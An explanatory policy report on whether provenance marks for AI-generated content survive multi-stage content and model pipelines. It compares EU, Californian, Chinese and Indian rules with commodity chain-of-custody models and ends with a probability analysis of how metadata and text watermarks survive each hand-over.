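# Can AI provenance obligations pass through multi-stage content and model pipelines?

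## Provenance duties, pipelines and hand-overs

Provenance is information about where a thing came from and what has happened to it since. Art dealers use the word for the list of a painting's past owners, and computer scientists use it similarly for data. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance as information about the people, activities and things involved in producing an item. This information is meant to help someone judge the item's quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

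Laws such as the European Union's AI Act oblige companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Buyers and sellers of palm oil, cocoa and timber have similar obligations, some from statutes and some from private certification schemes. In all these cases, the obligation begins with one party, and the item then moves on to others. A hand-over is any point at which content, a model or goods pass from one party or process to the next. The main legal question is how much of the provenance remains after several hand-overs.

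Provenance does not guarantee truth, because a genuine photograph with a flawless record can still mislead when someone posts it out of context. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards institute, acknowledges this limit on its first page.

### One system, two pipelines

A user might ask a company's AI system for a picture of a flooded railway station. The picture would enter a content pipeline, the steps between an AI system's output and the person who sees it. The system's written answers would enter a model pipeline, the steps by which one model is used to make another. These steps can include distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, and fine-tuning, which is training a finished model further on a smaller body of material. The numbers that make up a trained model are called its weights.

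| Hand-over | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| **The picture** | | |
| Generation | The provider, at a user's request | Produces the file and marks it |
| Editing | A designer | Crops the picture and adds a caption |
| Conversion | A news site's publishing software | Makes smaller copies in other formats |
| Upload | The news site and a social media platform | The site posts a copy; the platform compresses it again |
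| Screenshot | A reader | Captures the screen, which creates a new file |
| Repost | The reader and a second platform | The reader posts the screenshot without a source |
| **The text** | | |
| Collection | A data firm | Gathers thousands of the system's answers |
| Distillation | A second developer | Trains a smaller model on the answers |
| Release | The second developer and a model repository | The developer uploads the weights; the repository offers them for download |
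| Fine-tuning | A third party | Adapts the model to customer service and sells it as a chatbot |

Only the provider, of the parties in the table, knows for certain from its own records that the picture is synthetic. The publishing software runs automatically, and the reader is a private individual without compliance staff. NIST divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. Most of the technical measures in its survey apply to creation and consumption rather than publication, the stage that includes conversion, upload and reposting.

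### The four duties

A provenance duty is a legal or contractual obligation concerning this information. It can require a party to create a mark, keep it, pass it on, or check it.

The duty to create a mark falls most naturally on the provider, and the EU's marking rule puts it there. The duty to keep a mark means leaving it intact. China's rules on synthetic media forbid any organisation or individual to delete, alter or conceal the labels, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that summarises the main laws. The duty to check means looking for a mark and testing whether it is valid. California's AI Transparency Act gives part of this duty to large platforms from January 2027.

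The duty to pass on provenance information is the one people most easily confuse with the duty to keep it. In the palm oil trade, for example, a licensed trader may buy and sell certified oil without handling it, under the supply chain standard of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, RSPO (2020). The trader doesn't create certificates or inspect tanks, but on each sale must give the buyer the manufacturer's certificate number and the custody rule that applies to the oil.

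A company can do well at checking and disclosing provenance but badly at passing it on. LinkedIn reads the signed origin records in pictures that users upload and shows a small "cr" symbol on them, which visitors can click for details. But IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, points out that the displayed copy no longer contains the record, so a visitor who saves the picture cannot check its origin elsewhere.

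A party sometimes has a good reason to remove earlier provenance records. These records can expose where and exactly when a photographer took a picture, and tools for redacting individual entries are not yet common. IPTC therefore recommends that newsrooms strip all earlier records when they publish and attach a new one containing only facts the publisher will vouch for. If a statute required only "labelling", it would be unclear whether a newsroom that did this had complied, because it would have added a new mark but deliberately removed the old ones.

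### Three carriers of origin

The mark can sit in the file next to the content, in the content itself, or in a database somewhere else.

Metadata is a record attached to the file. Its main form is content credentials, which usually follow the standard of C2PA, a coalition whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A tool records how it made or edited the file and signs that record cryptographically, so later tampering can be detected. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that the signature fits only the exact bytes of the file, and that re-encoding, resizing, a screenshot or a platform's upload process will remove or invalidate the record.

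A watermark is a signal embedded in pixels, sound samples or words. People do not notice it, but a matching detector can find it. It holds little information, often just an identification number, but it stays with the content through many changes that destroy an attached record. Someone has to embed it before release, and a skilled attacker can remove it.

A fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from the content and stores in a registry, so that later copies can be matched to it. Fingerprinting does not change the content, so it also works for old archives. But a search may return the wrong item, and Kazempourradi and colleagues stress that this risk grows with the size of the registry.

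NIST mentions a method related to the fingerprint registry. The provider stores everything its system has produced and tells anyone who asks whether an item closely resembles any of it. In 2024, NIST found little research on how well this would work.

Providers can also combine the carriers. A watermark can hold the database ID of the full signed record, so anyone with a copy that has lost the record can look it up. C2PA calls such a link a soft binding, whether it uses a watermark or a fingerprint.

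The railway station picture can lose its attached record well before it reaches any platform. IPTC warns publishers that they will probably have to reconfigure their own publishing and delivery systems to stop them from stripping metadata, and that each resized version of a picture needs its own signature. The reader's later screenshot creates a new file with no record. Its pixels may still contain a watermark, and a fingerprint search may still succeed if somebody had registered the picture.

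Provenance is harder to preserve for text. In January 2026, Young and colleagues described signed metadata as workable only for text inside structured files such as PDFs and Office documents, and text watermarks as weak against paraphrase and unreliable in short passages. The C2PA standard has since expanded, and by July IPTC listed plain text and AI model files among its supported formats. A developer can therefore attach a signed record to model weights as well as to a picture. But a data firm that copies only the words of an answer still leaves any attached record behind.

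### Four custody models for goods

Traders in certified goods have long faced a version of this problem, because certified cocoa, for example, looks the same as any other cocoa. The chain of custody is the documented sequence of parties that held or changed a product. A custody model is the rule that links the certified farm to the claim on the packet. Four such models are in common use.

A chocolate factory buys 60 tonnes of cocoa: 10 from certified farm A, 10 from certified farm B and 40 from farms without a certificate. For simplicity, nothing is lost in processing.

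Under identity preservation, the factory keeps all three lots separate. It can sell 10 tonnes as farm A's cocoa, 10 as farm B's, and the remaining 40 as ordinary cocoa.

Under segregation, cocoa from farms A and B may share a silo, but the other 40 tonnes must be kept separate. The factory has 20 tonnes of fully certified cocoa, though a buyer may no longer be able to learn which farm a particular bean came from.

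Mass balance lets the factory tip all 60 tonnes into one silo and sell any of it as certified, up to 20 tonnes, because the limit depends on the accounts, not on which beans are in which bar. The accounts need to balance only over a set period, normally no longer than a year. *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), from the sustainability standards association ISEAL, gives the example of a factory that labels half its goods as certified every month. The factory uses 60 tonnes of certified and 20 tonnes of other material in its second month, and the reverse in its third. It still complies, because over four months it has bought 160 tonnes of each. Some schemes also let a company balance its accounts across several sites. In ISEAL's example, one of three factories never receives any certified material but still prints "33% of our product is sourced from certified farms" on everything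 it makes.

Book and claim cuts the physical link altogether. Farms A and B sell their 20 tonnes as ordinary cocoa to nearby buyers, and separately sell certificates for 20 tonnes. A chocolate maker on another continent can buy the certificates and make the claim without receiving any beans from either farm. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), the part of the international standard on this model, gives renewable electricity as a typical use, since wind power can't be kept separate from coal power in a shared grid. ISEAL includes the model because many manufacturers rely on it, but doubts that it strictly counts as chain of custody.

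The wording sellers may use depends on the supply chain model. For palm oil, RSPO lets users of identity-preserved and segregated oil state that a product contains certified oil. Under the mass balance and book-and-claim models, they may state only that the product contributes to the production of certified oil.

ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020), the general part of the standard, places a fifth model, controlled blending, between segregation and mass balance. Certified and other material are mixed in a known proportion, so the factory could truthfully label every bar as one-third certified. ISEAL at first treated this as a kind of mass balance. Its revised guidance, which *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* (2025) introduces, lists controlled blending by name. It also adds a stricter form of mass balance, in which even the uncertified share must have specified attributes, such as compliance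 with a given standard.

A product can move to a looser chain-of-custody model as it passes along the supply chain, but not to a stricter one, because once cocoa from farms A and B has shared a silo, no later paperwork can separate it again. An RSPO site, for example, must use the same model as its supplier or a looser one. From strictest to loosest, the models are identity preserved, segregated and mass balance.

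### Three legal patterns

A custody model determines what may be mixed together. Lawmakers and scheme owners must also decide who has to comply, and they have mostly used three patterns.

In a full-chain pattern, everyone who holds the product has a duty. RSPO imposes its requirements by contract on every organisation that both owns and physically handles certified oil, up to the last processing step. Shops that only sell the finished product do not need a certificate.

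A one-step rule, like the one in EU food law, requires each business to know only its direct supplier and direct customer. No single firm can describe the whole route of a contaminated ingredient, so inspectors trace it through one firm's records after another, and a gap in any firm's records can stop them.

A first-operator rule puts the main burden on whoever first places a product on the market, and a law can combine it with a lighter duty on later traders. The EU's 2010 timber regulation required the first firm to investigate whether the wood was legal, while later traders only had to record whom they bought from and sold to.

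For the railway station picture, a first-operator rule would bind the provider and leave the designer, the news site and both platforms largely free of obligations. A one-step rule would require the news site to be able to name the designer and the first platform, but not the provider. A full-chain rule would have to apply to the reader who took the screenshot or allow a break in the chain at that point.

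### Goods and data

A factory that sells a tonne of cocoa has a tonne less, and an inspector can weigh what came in and compare it with what went out. The comparison needs a conversion rate, since a kilogram of pods yields less than a kilogram of raw cocoa, but both quantities are finite and measurable.

Files behave differently because sharing or using them doesn't use them up. The designer who sends the picture to the news site still has it, and a single upload can lead to a million identical copies. The second developer can train on the same answers as many times as it likes. Model weights are files too, so the repository keeps its copy when the third party downloads them for fine-tuning.

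## What AI laws require at each hand-over

The European Union's rule on marking AI output puts the main duty on the first operator in the pipeline, the company that supplies the generating system. California, China and India have also put duties on platforms. None of the four clearly requires developers to keep the marks on content they use for training.

### The EU rule

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the provider of an AI system that generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name.

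Article 50(4) requires deployers to label certain AI content for people, whereas the provider's mark is for software to read. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except privately. Deployers must tell the audience when a picture, recording or video is a deep fake, meaning that it resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

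Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Nobody has to mark pictures or recordings made before August, so a large stock of synthetic content can lawfully circulate without marks.

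The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how it interprets these provisions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the Act.

Although the Act's recitals list methods for proving provenance among the possible marking techniques, the Commission concludes in point 73 that providers need not record or keep a full chain of the content's origin and later modifications. A mark can comply by conveying only that AI generated or manipulated the content. For example, if a picture passes through three AI tools, the Act doesn't require anyone to record which tools they were.

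### Edits, uploads and screenshots

Few EU duties apply to the picture of the flooded railway station once its provider has marked it. A designer who crops it with ordinary software has no marking duty. If the designer uses an AI editor, that editor's provider must mark the result only when the change goes beyond standard editing and substantially alters the picture or its meaning. The European Commission's list of exempt changes includes minor cropping, format conversion, compression and text translation. Summarising an article does require a mark, as does adding or removing a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning. These exceptions concern new marks, and Article 50(2) contains no separate duty for an editor to keep an existing one.

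If the news site's own staff generated the picture, the site is a deployer and must label the picture if it is a deep fake. If the site only publishes a picture that somebody else generated, it is not a deployer, even if it chooses to add a label. The same applies to the two social media platforms. In points 16 and 98, the Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks but accepts that the AI Act does not make them liable if they don't. The Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. Marks can help them do that, but a platform may try to meet this duty by other means.

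A private person who posts a deep fake for non-professional reasons does not have to label it either, so the reader who takes a screenshot of the station and reposts it breaks no EU marking rule.

Professional deployers should do slightly more. For example, an advertising agency that generates a deep fake should take proportionate steps, such as contracts with the companies that distribute the advertisement, so that the audience sees the label on first exposure. This is the closest the guidelines come to a duty to pass provenance on, and it covers only the visible label.

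The Act relies on the machine-readable mark being durable enough to survive hand-overs. Article 50(2) requires the provider's technical solution to be robust as far as is technically feasible, and the Commission interprets this as withstanding both common alterations and deliberate attacks. If the mark is lost during an upload, the platform has not broken any marking rule, and the provider can argue that a more robust mark was not technically feasible.

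### Output that no person reads

Article 50(2) is meant to help people recognise synthetic content, so the European Commission excludes output that people never see. An AI agent's web requests and intermediate reasoning need no mark (point 63), but a report or picture it makes for someone does. The rule also does not cover messages sent only between machines (point 68) or source code, including comments that form part of it. In film, game or advertising production, only the final output needs a mark.

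A narrow exemption for business systems (point 87) also applies, but only if the output is strictly technical, it goes to a limited number of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and the company does not intend it to leave those organisations.

The list of excluded content does not mention synthetic training data, and the text leaves open whether it is excluded. That seems to depend on how the data was produced.

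If the data firm in our model pipeline collects answers that a chatbot gave people, the chatbot's provider should have marked those answers when the chatbot gave them. But Article 50 doesn't require the data firm or the second developer to preserve the watermark, or even to look for it.

The second developer could instead have an AI system write a million answers straight into a training file. The case for an exemption is then stronger, because software processes the answers automatically and perhaps nobody reads them, which resembles the machine-to-machine exclusion. But that exclusion covers only output that no human is exposed to, and developers often check samples of their training data by hand. Some also publish whole datasets. The exemption for business systems doesn't fit easily either, since training text need not be technical and a published dataset leaves the company. The provider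 of a general-purpose system usually can't tell which requests are for training, and may find it simplest to mark everything.

Even on the strictest reading, the mark need not survive training. Model weights are not audio, images, video or text, so a developer can release them without a mark. Whoever builds a new system on those weights must mark its output, but need not mention the system whose answers were used in training, because the EU duty applies to each system separately.

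### Companies that build on other people's models

A company can become a provider without training a model. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* warns that Article 50(2) covers far more companies than the large model developers, including firms that wrap a third party's model in their own product, although companies tend to see it as a concern for those developers. The guidelines support this reading. They treat a company as the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The seller of the customer service chatbot in our model pipeline would therefore have to meet the full marking duty.

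Under point 74 of the guidelines, such a company may rely on marking by the model's developer or a specialist supplier if the marking meets the Act's requirements. The company remains responsible for showing that it does, so a small firm can be liable for a watermark that it didn't design and may not be able to inspect closely.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves the technical detail largely to a voluntary code, which independent experts completed in June 2026. Companies that sign the code can use its measures to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's page on the code, other companies must convince the authorities, case by case, that their own methods are adequate.

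*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) assumes that no single technique is good enough for most content. Measure 1.1 therefore commits signatories to two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The Code names no metadata standard, but IPTC concludes that C2PA's is the only technology that fits the description. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and do not suffice on their own.

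The marking required for text depends on its format. Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file needs both layers. Free-form text, such as an answer copied from a chat window, needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words. A data firm could therefore collect many thousands of short chatbot answers, none of which had to be marked.

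Measure 1.2 is the code's main rule on keeping marks. When someone feeds existing content into a signatory's AI system, the signatory must try to retain any metadata marking that follows an open standard, as far as technically feasible. The signatory may replace the metadata if that is necessary to keep the information accurate. Signatories must also use their terms of use or documentation to prohibit users from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata markings. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee compliance further downstream. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, signatories need only alert users in the documentation to the good practice of leaving markings intact, because a binding ban could conflict with the licence.

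Both parts concern only metadata. An AI editor that redraws a picture may erase another company's watermark, and Measure 1.2 does not commit signatories to preventing this. Signatories promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks, but a general-purpose editor is not made for that purpose.

Measure 1.3 covers optional, more detailed information, such as the names of the AI system and its provider, the time of generation and the type of edit.

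The code also partly specifies the Act's robustness requirement. Signatories undertake to make their solutions withstand recompression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning, to the extent technically feasible. If the solutions withstood all of these, the railway station picture would still be detectable at the end of the pipeline, without any duty on the people in between. The experiments later in this report test how realistic that is.

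Someone who receives the picture also needs to know which company's detector to use. At present, a fact-checker has to try the providers' detectors one after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a solution to this problem, such as putting a public signpost in the content that points to the right detector, routing queries through a standard interface, or running a shared detection service. A provider that shuts down without a replacement has to give its detector to the authorities so they can still check older content.

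For free-form text, signatories may restrict detection to verified experts because the results are less reliable. The drafters' non-exhaustive list of experts includes regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, but not developers who want to screen their training data.

### How marking by model developers became voluntary

The code was considerably stricter at first. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that signatories who supply models to other companies "will implement" marking before putting those models on the market. It would also have required signatories releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to build a watermark into the weights during training. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues,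 March 2026) only encouraged suppliers to implement marking before release to the market and dropped the watermark requirement for open-weight models.

| Commitment for signatories | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark output at the level of the model | Mandatory | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Build marks into open weights | Mandatory | Absent | Absent |
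| Keep marks on input | All detectable marks | Metadata | Metadata |
| Forbid removal in terms of use | All marks | All marks; notice is enough for open licences | Metadata only; notice is enough for open licences |
| Record the provenance chain | Mandatory where feasible | Optional | Optional |

The drafters explained these changes by saying that they had made parts of the first draft voluntary because those parts went beyond the Act's obligations. The European Commission likewise says in points 24 and 27 of its guidelines that Article 50 covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not models released as components for others to build on. It only encourages developers of such models to add marking.

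WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, had accepted in January that the duty falls on providers of systems. But it argued that marking at training was still essential for open-weight models, because anyone can use released weights to generate content outside the law's reach. After the second draft, it asked the drafters to restore the measure, which it considered within the Act's scope. It wrote that omitting the measure leaves a gap that "no downstream obligation can close".

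A deep fake can be published without anyone having to mark it. A developer who releases weights as a component has no duty under Article 50. A private individual can then download the weights, run them on a home computer and post the resulting deep fake. That person is not a deployer, and nobody has supplied a system to them.

The drafters have the better argument on the Act's wording, because Article 50(2) is addressed to "providers of AI systems". That determines whom the authorities can fine, but it does not answer WITNESS's practical point. The Act offers one other route to marking through Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks. The Commission says that marking may, where appropriate, be part of how they do this.

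The first draft's glossary also raised a technical objection, that marks in open weights have inherently limited security because the developer has to ship the watermarking key, at least implicitly, with the model. WITNESS conceded that current techniques do not fully withstand aggressive fine-tuning or model merging, but replied that "imperfect friction is still friction". It proposed that the original developer mark the model at training, fine-tuners preserve the mark where feasible, and hosting platforms make sure that models on their sites retain or receive one. In effect, this is a full-chain rule for the model pipeline. When Article 50 took effect in August, WITNESS was still calling for a duty on open-weight developers.

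Model developers can sign the code voluntarily. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories to the marking part include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have released open-weight models. The Chinese open-weight developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, and neither is Hugging Face, the largest model repository.

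### EU duties on training data and fine-tuning

Other articles of the AI Act apply to models directly. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, has a heading for synthetic data under which providers name the models that generated it. The duty covers open-source models too. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

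This is the nearest thing in EU law to a public record of model lineage, meaning which models and datasets a model descends from. It describes the model as a whole, so a reader can learn that a developer used another company's system but not which answers came from it. The synthetic data heading also probably misses some chatbot output, because it is for data that the provider generated or had others generate on its behalf. If a data firm sells the second developer a collection of chatbot answers, the developer may list it simply as a third-party dataset. If the answers were scraped from websites, they may be covered only by the general description of scraped data.

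Fine-tuners come under these model rules only if their changes are very large. In separate guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fine-tuner would need to use more than 2 × 10²⁴. A company that adapts the model to customer service with 6 × 10²¹ operations uses a thousandth of the original amount, far below the threshold. If the fine-tuner can't find out how much computing power the original training used, the threshold is a fixed value, normally a third of 10²³ operations. A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification.

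The same fine-tuner may therefore have to mark the chatbot's output without having to publish anything about the fine-tuning data. It is responsible for marking because it sells the modified system under its own name, however little computing power it used. A developer who trains a separate model on another system's answers has, on an ordinary reading, made a new model rather than modified an old one. The one-third threshold is then irrelevant, and the duty to publish depends on whether the new model is itself general-purpose.

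### California

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024. An amending act, AB 853, postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and extended it to platforms and model repositories. The original act applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. They must place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, stating the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The rule does not cover text, so the chatbot answers in our model pipeline need no mark. For images, it requires more information than EU law does.

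California also passes the duty to the next company by contract. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to maintain the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The original provider therefore keeps a role after the hand-over, which it doesn't under the EU rule. Revocation works better for a company that rents access to its model and can switch it off than for one that releases downloadable weights. The second company can't retrieve copies that people already have, and some open licences are irrevocable.

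From 1 January 2027, duties will also apply to large online platforms, meaning social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when the data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. To the extent technically feasible, they also must not knowingly strip the data or its digital signature. A platform that displays an origin symbol but serves copies without the underlying record, as IPTC found on LinkedIn, could have trouble meeting that last requirement.

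The protected information is "system provenance data", which describes the tool and not the user. WITNESS asked the EU drafters to make much the same distinction by requiring that information on tools and operations be retained and that personal details be protected by default.

The act covers model repositories from the same day. A website that offers the weights or source code of generative systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not add the required disclosures. This includes the open-weight models that the EU drafters left out, though "knowingly" matters a great deal for a repository with a vast number of uploads. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must also offer users the option of a signed record.

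California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, covers training. It requires developers of generative systems to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data generation. The law also applies to those who substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it. It does not require either group to identify the system that produced a given piece of synthetic text, or to keep the text's watermark.

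### China and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the people who handle content than the EU or Californian rules do. AI service providers must add a visible label to content that could mislead the public and a hidden one to the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but it must first make the user's labelling responsibilities clear in the user agreement and then keep records for at least six months.

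Platforms have to read the metadata of what users upload. If they find a hidden label, they must tell the audience that the content is synthetic. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be synthetic, they must describe it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither but they detect other traces of AI generation, they must describe it as suspected synthetic content. In each case, the platform must also add its name or code and a reference number to the metadata. The next recipient can then see that AI made the file and which platform handled it, which comes close to a duty to pass provenance on.

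Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it. The ban on tampering with labels covers malicious tampering and the tools for it. The weakness is that the rules require metadata but only encourage watermarks, so the reader's screenshot of the station would lose the hidden label even if the reader meant no harm. The second platform would then have to rely on the reader's declaration or its own detection.

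App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer AI generation and check their labelling materials. The measures have no equivalent rule for repositories of model weights, and they do not address training on labelled content.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective on the 20th. The new provisions cover realistic synthetic audio and visual content but not ordinary text, and they exempt routine editing in good faith. A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. It may not let users remove or suppress the label or metadata.

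In India, large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, verify the answer with technical measures, and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post, which is a heavier threat than a fixed fine, at least for a platform with many users. Like China, India focuses on the route from the AI service to the audience and has no specific rule for people who release, fine-tune or train models.

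### Duties by hand-over

The table covers the rules above. "No specific duty" means that none of them addresses the party in that role. The later section on audits covers whether platforms and developers comply.

| Party | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator** | Marks audio, images, video and text | Adds hidden disclosure to images, video and audio if the system has over 1 million monthly users | Adds metadata label, and a visible label where content could mislead | Adds visible label and permanent metadata to realistic audio and visual content |
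| **Editor** | AI tool's provider marks substantial changes; code signatories try to keep metadata on input | Provider of a large AI tool marks what it creates or alters | May not maliciously remove labels; must declare synthetic content when publishing it | AI service may not let users remove labels |
| **Platform** | Encouragement to preserve marks | From 2027, reads and displays provenance data and may not knowingly strip it | Reads metadata, labels content and adds its own entry | If large, asks users, verifies their answers and labels content |
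| **Model host** | No specific duty | From 2027, may not knowingly offer systems that fail to add disclosures | No specific duty for weights; app stores check labelling | No specific duty |
| **Fine-tuner** | Marks output if it supplies a system under its own name; model duties start above one third of original compute | Licensee keeps the system's ability to mark; publishes training-data summary after substantial changes | Generator's duties if it offers a public AI service | Generator's duties if it offers a service for creating content |
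| **Trainer on outputs** | No duty to keep marks; public summary if the new model is general-purpose | No duty to keep marks; summary states whether synthetic data generation was used | No specific duty beyond the ban on malicious removal | No specific duty |

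## What theory says about survival over many steps

The duties described above bind only some parties, so a mark has to survive a series of hand-overs where nobody coordinates how it is treated. In the simplest model, each hand-over preserves the mark with probability p, independently of the others, so the mark survives n hand-overs with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and five hand-overs, that is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

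| Chance of survival per hand-over | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

For a 90% chance over five hand-overs, each one would have to keep the record about 98% of the time.

Real hand-overs have different survival rates, so overall survival is the product of the separate rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. One very low rate makes the whole product low. For example, the reader's screenshot leaves the railway station picture without content credentials, no matter how careful the designer and the news site were. If five hand-overs each have a 90% rate, a law that makes one of them perfect raises overall survival only from 59% to 66%.

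Average rates can also mislead. Suppose half of all publishing software always keeps metadata and the other half always strips it. The average survival rate is 50% per hand-over, and multiplying it over three hand-overs gives 12.5%. But if each picture passes through the same software all three times, half of the pictures keep their metadata.

Combining material makes complete provenance harder to preserve. If an editor assembles a video from four clips, and each independently has a 59% chance of still having its record, all four records are present only 12% of the time. Food manufacturers have the same difficulty with ready meals. *The Economics of Traceability for Multi-Ingredient Products* models their supply chain as a three-tier network of suppliers linked by contracts on quality and information. A training dataset can have millions of items, so some records are almost certain to be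 missing.

### Adding a second carrier

The EU's code asks signatories for both signed metadata and a watermark. If metadata survives each hand-over with probability p and the watermark with probability q, and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)(1 − qⁿ)

If metadata survives each hand-over with probability p = 0.67 and a watermark with probability q = 0.9, then after three hand-overs the metadata survives 30% of the time, the watermark 73%, and at least one of them 81%. These values of p and q are illustrative, and the later sections on experiments and audits give measured rates.

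The two carriers may well fail together. Someone who redraws the picture with an AI editor and saves a new file can destroy both at once, and a determined forger will try to. Suppose such an event has a 5% chance at each hand-over, while the overall survival rates per hand-over stay at 0.67 for metadata and 0.9 for the watermark. The chance that at least one carrier survives three hand-overs then drops from 81% to 77%. If metadata survived only in files that also kept their watermark, it would add nothing, and the chance would be 73%.

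None of this helps content that never had a mark, such as the short chatbot answers the code exempts. If only 80% of AI pictures start out marked, the 81% survival rate over three hand-overs means that about 65% of all AI pictures are still marked at the end.

### The green-list test

A watermark often fades gradually, so a yes-or-no survival rate describes it poorly. The text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) is an example.

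A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the preceding token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Where several words would do, the model picks a green one more often than chance would predict. A detector that can reproduce the lists doesn't need the model. It counts the green tokens and computes

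z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the average for unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.25, a human writer who knows nothing of the lists would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If half the tokens are green, that is 50 more than expected, and z is about 8.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages exceed by chance.

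If someone rewrites part of the passage, the untouched tokens are still green half the time, but the new ones are green only a quarter of the time.

| Tokens left untouched | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 75 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 2.0 |

With half the tokens untouched, the average score is just above the threshold, and nearly half of such passages would fall below it. With a quarter untouched, the average is far below the threshold. A detector could use a lower threshold of 2, but it would then flag about 2% of human-written passages, or more than 20,000 in every million.

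A token counts as "untouched" only if it and the token before it both stay in place, because each token's list depends on the previous token. If a rewriter leaves one continuous half of the passage alone, about half of the signal remains. If the surviving tokens are instead scattered at random, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs remain intact, and z falls to about 2.

Longer passages are more resilient because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider 1,000 tokens under a strict version of the scheme, in which half the vocabulary is green and the model never uses a red token. Even someone who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way would leave 600 green ones, for a z of about 6.3. Each time the untouched share halves, the passage must be four times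 as long to keep the same score.

This matters for the data firm in our model pipeline because a dataset can have a detectable watermark even when none of its individual entries does. If only a tenth of the tokens in each 200-token answer are untouched, an answer scores about 0.8 on average, which is indistinguishable from chance. But 100 such answers together score about 8.2 if they share a key and the tester knows which answers to pool.

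The scheme is less effective on predictable text. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama", whichever list it is on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that most of the watermarked passages their detector missed were predictable in this way, and often near-copies of existing human text. Predictable words also make it harder for outside auditors to tell whether a provider uses a watermark at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) warns that small fluctuations in a nearly certain word choice can appear large in a statistical test, and that some of a model's ordinary preferences are indistinguishable from a watermark.

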